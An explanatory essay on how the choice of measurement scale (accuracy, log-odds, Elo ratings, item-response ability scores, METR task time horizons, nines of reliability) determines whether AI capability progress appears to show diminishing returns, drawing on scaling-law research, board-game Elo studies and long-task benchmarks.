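# Elo ratings, task time horizons and item-response scores: how the choice of scale decides whether AI capability shows diminishing returns

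## What a capability scale can and cannot say

Researchers usually plot AI progress on a graph, with time or computing power on the horizontal axis and a measure of capability on the vertical axis. Three measures are common. Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a system gets right. A rating or ability score is a single number that a statistical model estimates for each system from its wins and losses, or from its results on many benchmarks. The best-known example is the Elo rating used in chess. A task time horizon is the length of task that a system can finish with a given probability of success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

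These numbers give very different pictures of the same history. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, observe that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. A plot of accuracy on a single benchmark therefore climbs, then flattens. When they combined 38 benchmarks into one ability score per model, the scores of the leading models rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, found exponential growth. The time horizon at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019, rising 3,300-fold from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3. On the same tasks, the average success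 rate of the newest models had reached only about 50%.

So the same progress can be accurately plotted as a plateau, a line or an exponential. Returns diminish when each equal addition of an input yields a smaller gain in output than the last, and whether a gain is smaller depends on the units used to measure it.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Most discussions of this problem still use the vocabulary of the psychologist S. S. Stevens. His paper *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information the scale is meant to carry.

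An ordinal scale gives only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. Any increasing function of the numbers would preserve the order. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too, and the only permitted changes are to the unit and the zero point, in the form x′ = ax + b with a positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. The rise from 10 to 20 °C equals the rise from 20 to 30 °C, and the Fahrenheit figures (50, 68 and 86) preserve that equality. The conversion does not preserve ratios, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is only 1.36 times 50. A ratio scale, such as length, duration or absolute temperature, has a true zero and permits only multiplication by a constant, as in converting inches to feet. Measured in kelvins, 20 °C is about 3.5% hotter than 10 °C.

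Different claims about AI progress require different types of scale. A scale that only ranks systems is enough to say that one is better than another. Saying that progress is slowing means comparing this year's gain with last year's, which requires a scale with equal intervals. Changing the unit or zero point of such a scale cannot turn a straight line into a curve. A claim that capability doubles every seven months requires a ratio scale, because adding a constant to every value would destroy the doubling.

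In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) applied the typology to AI. Perrier classed leaderboard positions as ordinal, and training time, energy use and parameter counts as ratio scales. The only example of an interval scale was a "hypothetical" capability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers.

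Accuracy is a ratio scale when it counts correct answers, because 80 right answers are twice 40. As a measure of the ability behind those answers, it is a much weaker scale, and Stevens's 1959 version of his classification, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal. Similarly, the minutes in a time horizon form a ratio scale of duration, but a system with twice the time horizon does not necessarily have twice the ability. Whether any scale of AI capability has true intervals is in dispute.

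The typology itself is also disputed. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson objected that designers of statistical software had adopted it without answering the early criticisms of it. The most useful idea here is the practical test at the end of Stevens's 1946 paper, which is to change the values and see whether the scale still serves its purpose. If it does after its values are squared or cubed, it is not an interval scale. A leaderboard that people consult only to pick the best model would still serve its purpose after either change.

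### How relabelling bends a curve

A monotone transformation is a relabelling that keeps the order of the values but may stretch or squeeze the gaps between them. Squaring positive numbers is one, and taking logarithms is another. Its effect on a curve follows from the chain rule. If y(t) is a score over time and g is an increasing function, the curvature of the relabelled score is

g′(y) · y″ + g″(y) · (y′)²

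If the original curve is concave, gains shrink and y″ is negative, so the first term is negative. If g curves upward, the second term is positive. The new plot is straight where the two terms cancel exactly, and convex, showing accelerating gains, where the second outweighs the first. Because g is increasing, the ranking of the systems does not change.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives the example of a score that grows as the tenth power of time. The logarithm of that score grows as ten times the logarithm of time, so the first curve keeps getting steeper while the second keeps getting flatter. Ord also discusses chess programs, which papers have described as improving only linearly, in contrast to other fields of AI. The improvement looks linear because those papers plotted Elo. Over the same years, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rose exponentially. Ord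 finds it unclear which description is better.

Transforming a test's scores cannot separate two systems that have the same score, so a flat stretch of a curve stays flat on any scale. A flattening accuracy curve may have either of two causes, which call for different remedies. The percentage scale may be compressing real differences near its top, in which case a different scale will show them again. Or the test may lack questions hard enough to tell the systems apart, in which case it needs harder ones. Ho and colleagues expect, for example, that two OpenAI models of clearly different strength, o1 and o3, would both score nearly perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. No transformation of those scores could recover the difference between the models.

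A scale with no upper bound can have the same problem, because the tests behind it are finite. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds in the rest of its title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

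### The logistic curve behind three scales

Elo ratings, item-response scores and time horizons look unrelated, but they share one piece of mathematics. Each starts from a difference between two numbers, one for the system and one for whatever it faces, and converts the difference into a probability of success. Statisticians call the converting curve a link function. The usual choice is the logistic curve, written σ:

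σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

At x = 0 the probability is 50%. Each further unit of x takes it to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so equal steps along the bottom produce ever smaller steps up the side. Running the curve backwards gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

x = ln(p / (1 − p))

Probability has a floor at 0 and a ceiling at 1. Log-odds have neither, and run from minus infinity to plus infinity.

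In Elo, a player who leads by d rating points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is the logistic curve with a different base and unit. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The underlying model is Bradley–Terry, which gives each player a positive strength and sets the odds of winning equal to the ratio of the strengths. As Ord points out, Elo is the logarithm of this strength, with constants chosen to match an earlier chess system. Multiplying every strength by the same number leaves the odds unchanged and adds the same number of points to every Elo rating, so taking the logarithm turns a ratio scale into an interval scale.

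In item response theory the opponent is a question or a whole test. Ho and colleagues model a system's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the system's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α the discrimination, or how sharply scores rise with capability. The computer finds the values of all three that best reproduce the observed scores. The fit cannot settle where zero lies or how large a unit is, so the researchers fix both by convention, setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that convention GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The research group Epoch AI, which publishes a rescaled version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), puts the same model at 150, and Claude Fable 5, released ten months later, at 162.48. It would be a mistake to read this as an improvement of 8%, for the same reason that 68 °F is not 36% hotter than 50 °F.

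For the time horizon, the opponent is a task and its difficulty is the time t that a human needs for it. Kwa and colleagues fit

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where h is the system's horizon and β the slope. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon the difference is zero and the chance of success is 50%, which is how the horizon gets its definition. The departure from ordinary item response theory is that difficulty comes from timing people and not from the pattern of AI successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, accordingly classify the method as item response theory with human time as an added variable.

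Elo ratings and ECI scores go directly into the differences in their formulas. METR reports the task horizon h, but the difference in its formula uses log h. The horizon therefore corresponds to Bradley–Terry strength, and its logarithm to an Elo rating. A steady yearly gain in chess programs' Elo points and a steady doubling of task horizons have the same mathematical form, and the doubling sounds explosive only because METR reports h instead of log h.

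Ho and colleagues also found this link between ability scores and horizons in data. Across models with both measures, the horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the ability score. This fit explains 85% of the variation in log horizon. GPT-5's C is 1.05 higher than GPT-4's. By the formula, that gain raises the horizon from about 4 minutes to about 3 hours, a factor of 48. On a benchmark of difficulty 0 and slope 1, it raises the expected score from 83% to 93%. A second gain of 1.05 would multiply the horizon by 48 again but add less than 5 points to the score.

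Equal ratios of task length do not always correspond to equal steps in difficulty. METR assumed that difficulty for AI systems rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and estimated the shape of the curve from the data instead. Their curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

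### One system on three scales

An invented system makes the differences easy to see. Suppose it works in steps, and its error rate per step halves every year, from 8% to 0.5%. If it gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets n in a row right with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to a required success rate s and solving for n gives the longest chain it can complete at that rate:

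H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula on two simplifying assumptions: accuracy is the same at every step, and the system never repairs a mistake, so a single error sinks the task. Neither holds in general for real systems. With s at 50%, the five years look like this:

| Year | Error per step | Accuracy per step | Log-odds | Steps chained at 50% success |
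|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 92% | 2.44 | 8 |
| 2 | 4% | 96% | 3.18 | 17 |
| 3 | 2% | 98% | 3.89 | 34 |
| 4 | 1% | 99% | 4.60 | 69 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 5.29 | 138 |

Accuracy rises by 4 points, then 2, then 1, then half a point, so a plot of it appears to level off. Log-odds rise by 0.74, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.70, which plots as almost a straight line. The chain of steps doubles each year. Five more years of halving the error rate would bring accuracy to 99.98% and the chain to more than 4,400 steps.

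The doubling follows from the formula for H. For small errors, ln(p) is close to minus the error rate, so H is about 0.69 divided by the error, and halving the error doubles H. The log-odds rise steadily because the example is in the high-accuracy range. When success is nearly certain, log-odds are almost the same as the logarithm of 1/error, so each halving adds about ln 2, or 0.69. At lower accuracy, each halving adds more. For example, cutting the error from 80% to 40% raises the log-odds by 1.79.

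As the error approaches zero, H goes to infinity. Ord makes the same point about the mean time between failures, an engineering measure that would become infinite when a system's reliability reached 100%, even though nothing about the system itself would be infinite. He thinks METR's horizon behaves somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, and other systems could still be far more capable. The chain in the table is also simpler than METR's horizon. METR defines a long task as one that nobody could split into independent pieces, so it counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

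Which scale to use depends on what one wants from the system. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical software engineers who use AI coding agents. One has to check the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right at each check. This engineer's gains shrink toward zero as accuracy nears 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job at a tolerable risk of failure, and keeps benefiting each time the error rate halves.

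### Three meanings of diminishing returns

The table's rows are years, and it doesn't show how much computing power each halving took. Arguments about diminishing returns often switch between three different inputs: one more unit of computing power, a multiplication of computing power, and one more year.

Fogelson and colleagues use a standard scaling law, a fitted formula that relates the computation used to train a model to the model's prediction error. They calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, if the system in the top row of the table used 1 unit of compute, the systems in the rows below it would need 90, 8,100, 729,000 and about 66 million units.

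Per unit of compute, returns diminish on every scale in the table, including the one that doubles. Between the top two rows, one extra step in the chain costs about 10 units. Between the bottom two it costs nearly a million. (A scale that raised H to the power 6.5 would be roughly straight even here, though it is hard to think of a use for it.)

Whether returns per multiplication of compute shrink, hold steady or grow depends on the scale. Each 90-fold increase adds half as much accuracy as the one before, about the same amount of log-odds, and twice as many steps. A researcher who reports diminishing returns and another who reports constant returns may therefore both mean returns per multiplication of compute, possibly for the same models.

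Progress per year also depends on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. If it grows tenfold a year, the scaling law implies that the error rate halves about every two years. If it grows threefold a year, a halving takes about four. The law relating compute to error is the same in both cases, and the curve over calendar time flattens only because money, chips or ideas arrive more slowly.

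## The case that returns to compute are diminishing

The estimate that halving the error rate takes 90 times as much compute comes from research on prediction loss, as does much of the case for diminishing returns. A language model in training reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Prediction loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

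### How loss falls with compute

OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that loss falls as a small power of training compute, C^(−0.050). The philosopher Toby Ord calculates in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that halving the loss therefore requires doubling compute 20 times, which is a factor of about a million. OpenAI's data covered one such halving, from 6 to 3.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a fuller formula, which researchers call the Chinchilla law after the model that came out of the same work:

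loss = E + P/N^a + Q/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is a floor. Some of what people write next is unpredictable, and no model can remove that part of the loss. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget C has to trade the size of the model against the amount of text. At the best trade-off N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and D as C^(a/(a+b)). Both fractions in the formula then shrink as the same power of compute:

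loss − E ∝ C^(−α), where α = ab/(a + b)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the constants as E = 1.69, P = 406.4, Q = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. These make α about 0.154, so 2^(1/α) is about 90.

The two prices, a million and 90, differ because OpenAI's law describes the whole loss and the 90-fold figure describes only the part above the floor. Putting the constants into the formula shows how the two behave:

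| Training compute (operations) | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.315 | 2.005 |
| 9 × 10^24 | 0.158 | 1.848 |
| 8 × 10^26 | 0.079 | 1.769 |
| 7 × 10^28 | 0.040 | 1.730 |

Each row uses 90 times the compute of the row above. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.157, the second by 0.079 and the third by 0.039, so on this scale returns diminish even when compute is multiplied by the same factor each time. No amount of compute can reduce a total loss of 2 to 1. Ord therefore thinks the Chinchilla results make the picture worse, if anything, than OpenAI's did.

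The figure of 90 depends on the fit. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to a different body of text and found a = b = 0.353, which puts α at 0.176 and means that a halving takes about 50 times as much compute. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula also becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated beyond the models used to fit it. The lower rows of the table are far outside the range of those models.

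### From loss to accuracy

Few people care about prediction loss for its own sake. Fogelson and colleagues get from loss to benchmark accuracy in three steps, extending an argument that Schaeffer and colleagues made in 2023. Let L be the loss above the floor. Since L is roughly −ln p, the model gets a token right with probability p = e^(−L). Suppose an answer is T tokens long, every token has to be right, and the errors are independent. The chance of a correct answer is then p multiplied by itself T times. Finally, L is a power of compute, A·C^(−α), so

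accuracy = e^(−LT) = exp(−A · C^(−α) · T)

When LT is small, e^(−LT) is close to 1 − LT, so the error rate is close to LT. Halving the error rate then means halving the loss, which takes 2^(1/α) times the compute.

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this formula is an S-shaped curve that statisticians know as the Gompertz curve. Here it is for a test on which the first model has an LT of 4:

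| Compute | LT | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.8% | |
| 90 | 2 | 13.5% | 11.7 |
| 8,100 | 1 | 36.8% | 23.3 |
| 729,000 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 23.9 |
| 66 million | 0.25 | 77.9% | 17.2 |
| 5.9 billion | 0.125 | 88.2% | 10.4 |
| 530 billion | 0.0625 | 93.9% | 5.7 |

The curve is steepest at an accuracy of 1/e, or about 37%. Each tenfold increase in compute adds more accuracy than the last below that point and less above it. Ten times the compute lifts a model from 37% to about 50%, from 90% to about 93%, and from 99% to about 99.3%. A benchmark can therefore show increasing returns to each tenfold increase in compute while it is hard and diminishing returns once it is easy, with no change in how the models improve.

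The derivation ignores that tokens vary in difficulty, that errors tend to cluster, and that a correct answer can often be worded in several ways. But the formula also fits data collected without its assumptions. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues ran 130 experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and looked for a simple law connecting training compute directly to accuracy on 12 benchmarks. After rescaling the multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counted as zero, they settled on −ln(accuracy) = A/C^α, which is the same formula with T absorbed into A. They then fitted the law to models trained with less compute and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much. The predictions were off by 2 points on average, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set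 of school mathematics problems.

The Apple experiments extrapolate over only a 6.7-fold increase in compute, on a curve where halving the error takes a 90-fold increase. They also cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now spend heavily on later stages too, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that those stages can change accuracy.

Inference compute follows a similar pattern. One way to use it is to let a model try a problem k times and count a success if any attempt passes a check. Fogelson and colleagues report that the logarithm of the success rate is often close to −ak^(−b), where a and b are positive constants. This is the same curve, with attempts in place of training compute.

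### What Thorstad, Ord and Altman conclude

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) uses this kind of relation to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were far more intelligent than people. Thorstad claims that exponential growth in computer capacities has led "at best to linear growth in performance" on almost any measure. The main evidence is a 2022 survey in which Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance grew linearly. If intelligence behaves like these measures, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

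Thorstad expects the objection that these measures track intelligence poorly, and asks defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis to propose others that do show exponential growth. The amount of hardware is not an adequate measure. The best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Anyone who accepts that would also need to explain why intelligence in this sense should bring a matching increase in the ability to design better AI.

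Two of the five measures, performance in chess and Go, are weaker evidence than they look because they are in Elo points, a scale on which exponential growth in the odds of winning appears as a straight line. METR's time horizon, published the following year, grows exponentially and so partly answers the invitation. But Thorstad also asks for the measure to be connected with the ability to design AI, and a longer horizon on software tasks doesn't automatically show that connection. Diminishing returns would not rule out an explosion in any case, because AI systems that did research might increase the inputs fast enough to compensate. Thorstad doesn't claim otherwise, and the argument is one of five that together are meant to put the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion.

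Ord objects to how people read charts. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, its chart showed accuracy on a hard school mathematics competition rising in a straight line with compute. The compute axis was logarithmic, so equal gains in accuracy needed exponentially more compute, which computer scientists usually take as a sign of brute force. Ord adds that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before, and that in most areas of life anyone who spent 70 times as much would expect to notice a difference. (By the Chinchilla exponent, a 70-fold increase cuts the loss above the floor by 48%.) He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that runs a podcast, that developers had already halved the error once by using a million times more compute, and that after one more such halving it was "probably" "game over".

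The million-fold figure is the most striking number in Ord's case and the one that depends most on the choice of scale. It is the increase in compute needed to halve the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. Under the Chinchilla law, halving only the removable part three times takes 729,000 times as much compute, which is less than Ord's figure for a single halving. Loss is also logarithmic, so a fall from 6 to 3 means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct token has risen from 0.25% to 5%, a factor of 20.

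Ord's point about algorithms doesn't depend on the scale. He cites Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Because this reduction applies to every result, the next gain still takes the same multiple of the compute needed for the last one. Only a change in the exponent would alter that multiple. Fogelson and colleagues point to recent work by a co-author, Hans Gundlach, which found that much algorithmic progress does raise the exponent, so Ord may be too pessimistic.

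Ord calls progress over time impressive, even though progress per unit of resources is not. He allows that the financial returns could grow much faster than the technical measures do, and he does not conclude that scaling was a mistake.

In *Three Observations*, an essay of February 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agrees with critics that intelligence shows diminishing returns to resources. His first observation is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". His second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, which describes change over time and does not alter that logarithmic relationship. His third is that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", from which he infers that exponentially growing investment has no reason to stop soon.

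The whole argument depends on the third observation. If intelligence I is the natural logarithm of resources R, and value grows as e^(kI), then value equals R^k. With k at one half, a hundred times the spending brings ten times the value, so returns diminish in money as well as in intelligence. They increase only if k is greater than 1. Growth that is literally super-exponential would eventually produce increasing returns, but the essay offers no data on whether it has done so yet, and its author runs a company that depends on the investment continuing.

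### Computation spent on one long task

A developer can also use more computation by letting a finished model work longer on a task. *EdgeBench* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance, measured the effect. Five models each worked for 12 hours at a time on 134 tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific analysis and formal mathematics, and received feedback on the solutions they submitted. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 39.0 out of 100 across all tasks after two hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve. Doubling the time from two hours to four added 6.7 points, and doubling it again added 4.1. An S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time fitted the five models' average scores much better than a straight line did.

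Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, went further in September. They combined results from EdgeBench with runs on AutoLab, a similar collection of research and engineering tasks, and analysed 71 tasks in ten categories with ten model versions, four or five to a category. In their model the odds of the score, meaning the score divided by its distance from the maximum, grow as a power of computation:

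q/(1 − q) = e^A · (τ/τ₀)^κ

Here q is the score as a fraction of the maximum, τ is the share of the time budget used so far, and τ₀ is the first checkpoint. Doubling the computation multiplies the odds by 2^κ. The researchers estimated A and κ for each model from its results on other benchmarks, fitted the curves to the early part of the runs, and predicted the later scores with a typical error of 2.3 points. A straight line in log time, given the same inputs, did somewhat worse in eight of the ten categories.

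As the EdgeBench runs went on, average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9, but the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last, with declines in all ten categories. Part of the fall comes from measuring progress over intervals of equal length. The first interval, from two hours to four, doubles the computation, while the last, from ten hours to twelve, adds only a fifth. Even if every doubling brought the same gain, fewer models would improve in the last interval. The fall is therefore firm evidence of diminishing returns per hour, but weaker evidence of diminishing returns per doubling of computation.

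Someone paying by the hour cares about the first kind. Zheng and colleagues built a rule that predicts at each checkpoint whether further work is worth its cost, and tested it by replaying recorded runs. The rule would have cut running time by 33% on AutoLab for a 2.4% lower score, and by 31% on EdgeBench for a 3.3% lower score.

Although returns diminish within a single run, newer models don't necessarily flatten at the same level. On 18 EdgeBench tasks where models started from similar scores, a model from April 2026 gained about eight times as much in the first two hours as one from September 2025, so the curve has moved up quickly from one generation of models to the next.

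### Nines of reliability

The direct reply to all this is that accuracy flattens because the test has a ceiling at 100%, however fast the underlying ability grows. Engineers often count reliability in nines instead: 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The number of nines is log₁₀(1/ε), where ε is the error rate. Fogelson and colleagues substitute their formula for ε and get

log(1/ε) ≈ α log C − log(AT)

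This is a straight line in log compute and has no upper limit. The last three steps in the accuracy table above add 17, 10 and 6 points of accuracy, which looks like a plateau, but they also add 0.25, 0.27 and 0.29 of a nine, and further steps would approach a constant 0.30. When every failure is expensive, nines are arguably the more natural scale, because each additional nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures.

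This correctly answers someone who infers from a flattening benchmark that models have stopped improving, but it has two limits. First, real tests contain mislabelled and ambiguous questions, as Krajewski and colleagues note. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 98% and its measured nines stop at 1.7. Second, some flattening curves don't straighten out on another scale. Claude Opus 4.8's scores on EdgeBench were near 50%, far from any ceiling at 100%, and its gains still shrank. In log-odds, it gained 0.27 from the first doubling of time, 0.16 from the second, and about 0.10 per doubling after that. Its gains measured in nines also shrank.

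Changing the scale doesn't change the compute needed for a given improvement either. If a score S equals a + b·log₁₀ C, where C is compute, then adding one point multiplies the compute required by 10^(1/b), so each point takes more additional compute than the last. At the Chinchilla exponent, one more nine takes about 3 million times the compute. This growth doesn't come from the design of a test, as the flattening at 100% does. It applies to any scale that is linear in log compute, including nines and, on the evidence that Fogelson and colleagues cite, the ability scores of Ho and colleagues.

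With algorithms held fixed, returns per unit of compute would stop diminishing only if each halving of the error rate multiplied the system's value by at least 90. Altman's third observation amounts to a claim that economic value grows that fast. Benchmark scores can't settle whether it does, so the evidence would have to come from what AI systems earn.

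## The case for measuring by contests: Elo ratings

The main argument for rating AI systems by contests is easiest to see in chess, where being better means winning more often. A rating that predicts who will win therefore measures playing ability directly, whereas an exam score is only evidence of the ability behind it.

Contests also avoid the problem of relabelling. Ratings depend only on who came out ahead in each game, so stretching or squeezing the underlying scores cannot change them. The spacing between two players' ratings comes from how often the weaker one wins. If the stronger player always won, the results would give only a ranking. The scale also has no built-in maximum, since a player who outgrows one opponent can move on to a stronger one.

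### From strength to rating points

If γᵢ is player i's strength in the Bradley–Terry model behind Elo, the expected score against player j is

E = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Fogelson and colleagues explain this as a lottery, an interpretation they take from Ord. Each player holds a number of tickets equal to their strength, and a single draw picks the winner. A player with three tickets beats a player with one ticket three times out of four. Doubling a player's tickets doubles their odds of beating any given opponent.

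An Elo rating is r = 400 · log₁₀(γ), so a lead of d points means a strength ratio γᵢ/γⱼ of 10^(d/400). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction above by γᵢ then gives back the Elo formula:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Lead in points | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The expected score equals the chance of winning only in games without draws. In chess, a draw counts as half a point (Chance, *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*).

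Now suppose strength grows as a power of training compute, γ ∝ C^k. Taking logarithms gives

r = 400k · log₁₀(C) + constant

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 400 × k Elo points and multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by 10^k. If k is 0.6, that is 240 points and about a fourfold increase in the odds. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the same results form a straight line in Elo and an exponential curve in odds.

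Returns can still diminish when strength multiplies steadily. If k is below 1, each added unit of compute raises both strength and Elo by less than the last. Strength grows faster than compute only if k is above 1.

### How many points a tenfold increase in compute buys

The best-known measurements are several years old. In 2021 Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a method by which a neural network learns a game from playing itself, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Saved copies from different stages of training then played each other, 1,024 matches to a pair and about 700 million in all. Between the level of random play and the level of perfect play, the best rating for a given amount of compute rose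 by 500 points per tenfold increase, on every size of board. Jones sums this up as a rule that a player with twice the compute of its opponent wins about two-thirds of the time. (The exact figure for 500 points is 70%.)

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) applied the same method to Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game whose board has rotating quarters. They trained networks of many sizes, six times each, and rated pools of 1,326 and 714 players. In both games strength grew as C^0.55, or 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. They could not explain why the gain in Hex had been more than twice as large, but suggested the choice of game or the network design as possible reasons.

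*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), the survey Thorstad relies on, covers historical chess and Go programs. Across 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. Across 104 results for Go programs since 1990, it was associated with 246 more. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go.

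These historical slopes isolate the effect of computing power less well than the experimental ones, because later programs had better algorithms as well as faster machines. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program on a single 1994 desktop computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue. The regression therefore probably overstates the effect of computing power by including some gains from better algorithms. But when Deep Blue's engineers planned their hardware, they assumed a slope that was not much lower, about 200 points for every tenfold gain in speed. Thompson and colleagues separately estimated progress over calendar time at 37.6 points a year in chess and 84 in Go.

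The newest work extends the method to single-player games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (October 2026) rated agents trained on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They gave every agent the same set of levels and counted each level as a match, which the agent with the higher score won. They then fitted a straight line to the ratings of agents trained with 10^15 to 10^17 operations and extrapolated it to 10^18, where the forecasts missed by 41 and 45 points. A line fitted to the average game score did much worse, because a newly learned skill can bring a sudden jump in reward.

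At 10^19 operations, both forecasts were about 80 points too high, an error of 11 percentage points in the predicted win rate. For models sized according to the scaling law, the last tenfold increase added about 210 points in Starpilot but only about 123 in Craftax. One step is not enough to establish a slowdown, but it is a reason not to extend the Craftax line much further.

| Contest | Source | Points per tenfold of compute | Exponent k | Expected score with twice the compute |
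|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Jones | 500 | 1.25 | 70% |
| Connect Four, Pentago | Neumann and Gros | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Chess programs | Thompson and colleagues | 242 | 0.61 | 60% |
| Go programs | Thompson and colleagues | 246 | 0.62 | 60% |
| Starpilot | Zheng and colleagues | 241 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Craftax | Zheng and colleagues | 224 | 0.56 | 60% |

Hex is the only game here in which strength grew faster than compute. In the others, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of winning by about four, so returns per unit of compute diminish even when measured in odds.

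### Trying again as a yardstick

Some of this growth needs no skill. Suppose two players make random attempts at a task, one making n and the other m, and the player with the best single attempt wins. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first player wins with probability n/(n + m). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with strength equal to the number of attempts, so making ten times as many attempts adds exactly 400 points on any task where ties don't occur. A player who makes twice as many attempts as the opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Jones had noticed that doubling compute in Hex also won about two-thirds of matches, but treated the resemblance as a coincidence until someone could check other games.

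Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) proved the result in *When Agents Slow Down* and applied it to judge how well AI agents use computation while they work. They gave four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems in programming and machine learning. Each "player" in their tournament was an agent at a given budget, represented by its best solution so far. Several agents initially gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. By the largest budgets, the gains of all four had fallen below that rate in the pooled results, so starting afresh would have worked better than continuing. The flattening that EdgeBench found in raw scores also appears in Elo, so changing the scale does not remove it.

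The yardstick can help decide how to divide a token budget among sessions. On a puzzle about packing shapes, one agent's slope dropped below 400 at 38 million tokens, so Liu and colleagues predicted that it should split 100 million tokens among three separate sessions. The three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355.

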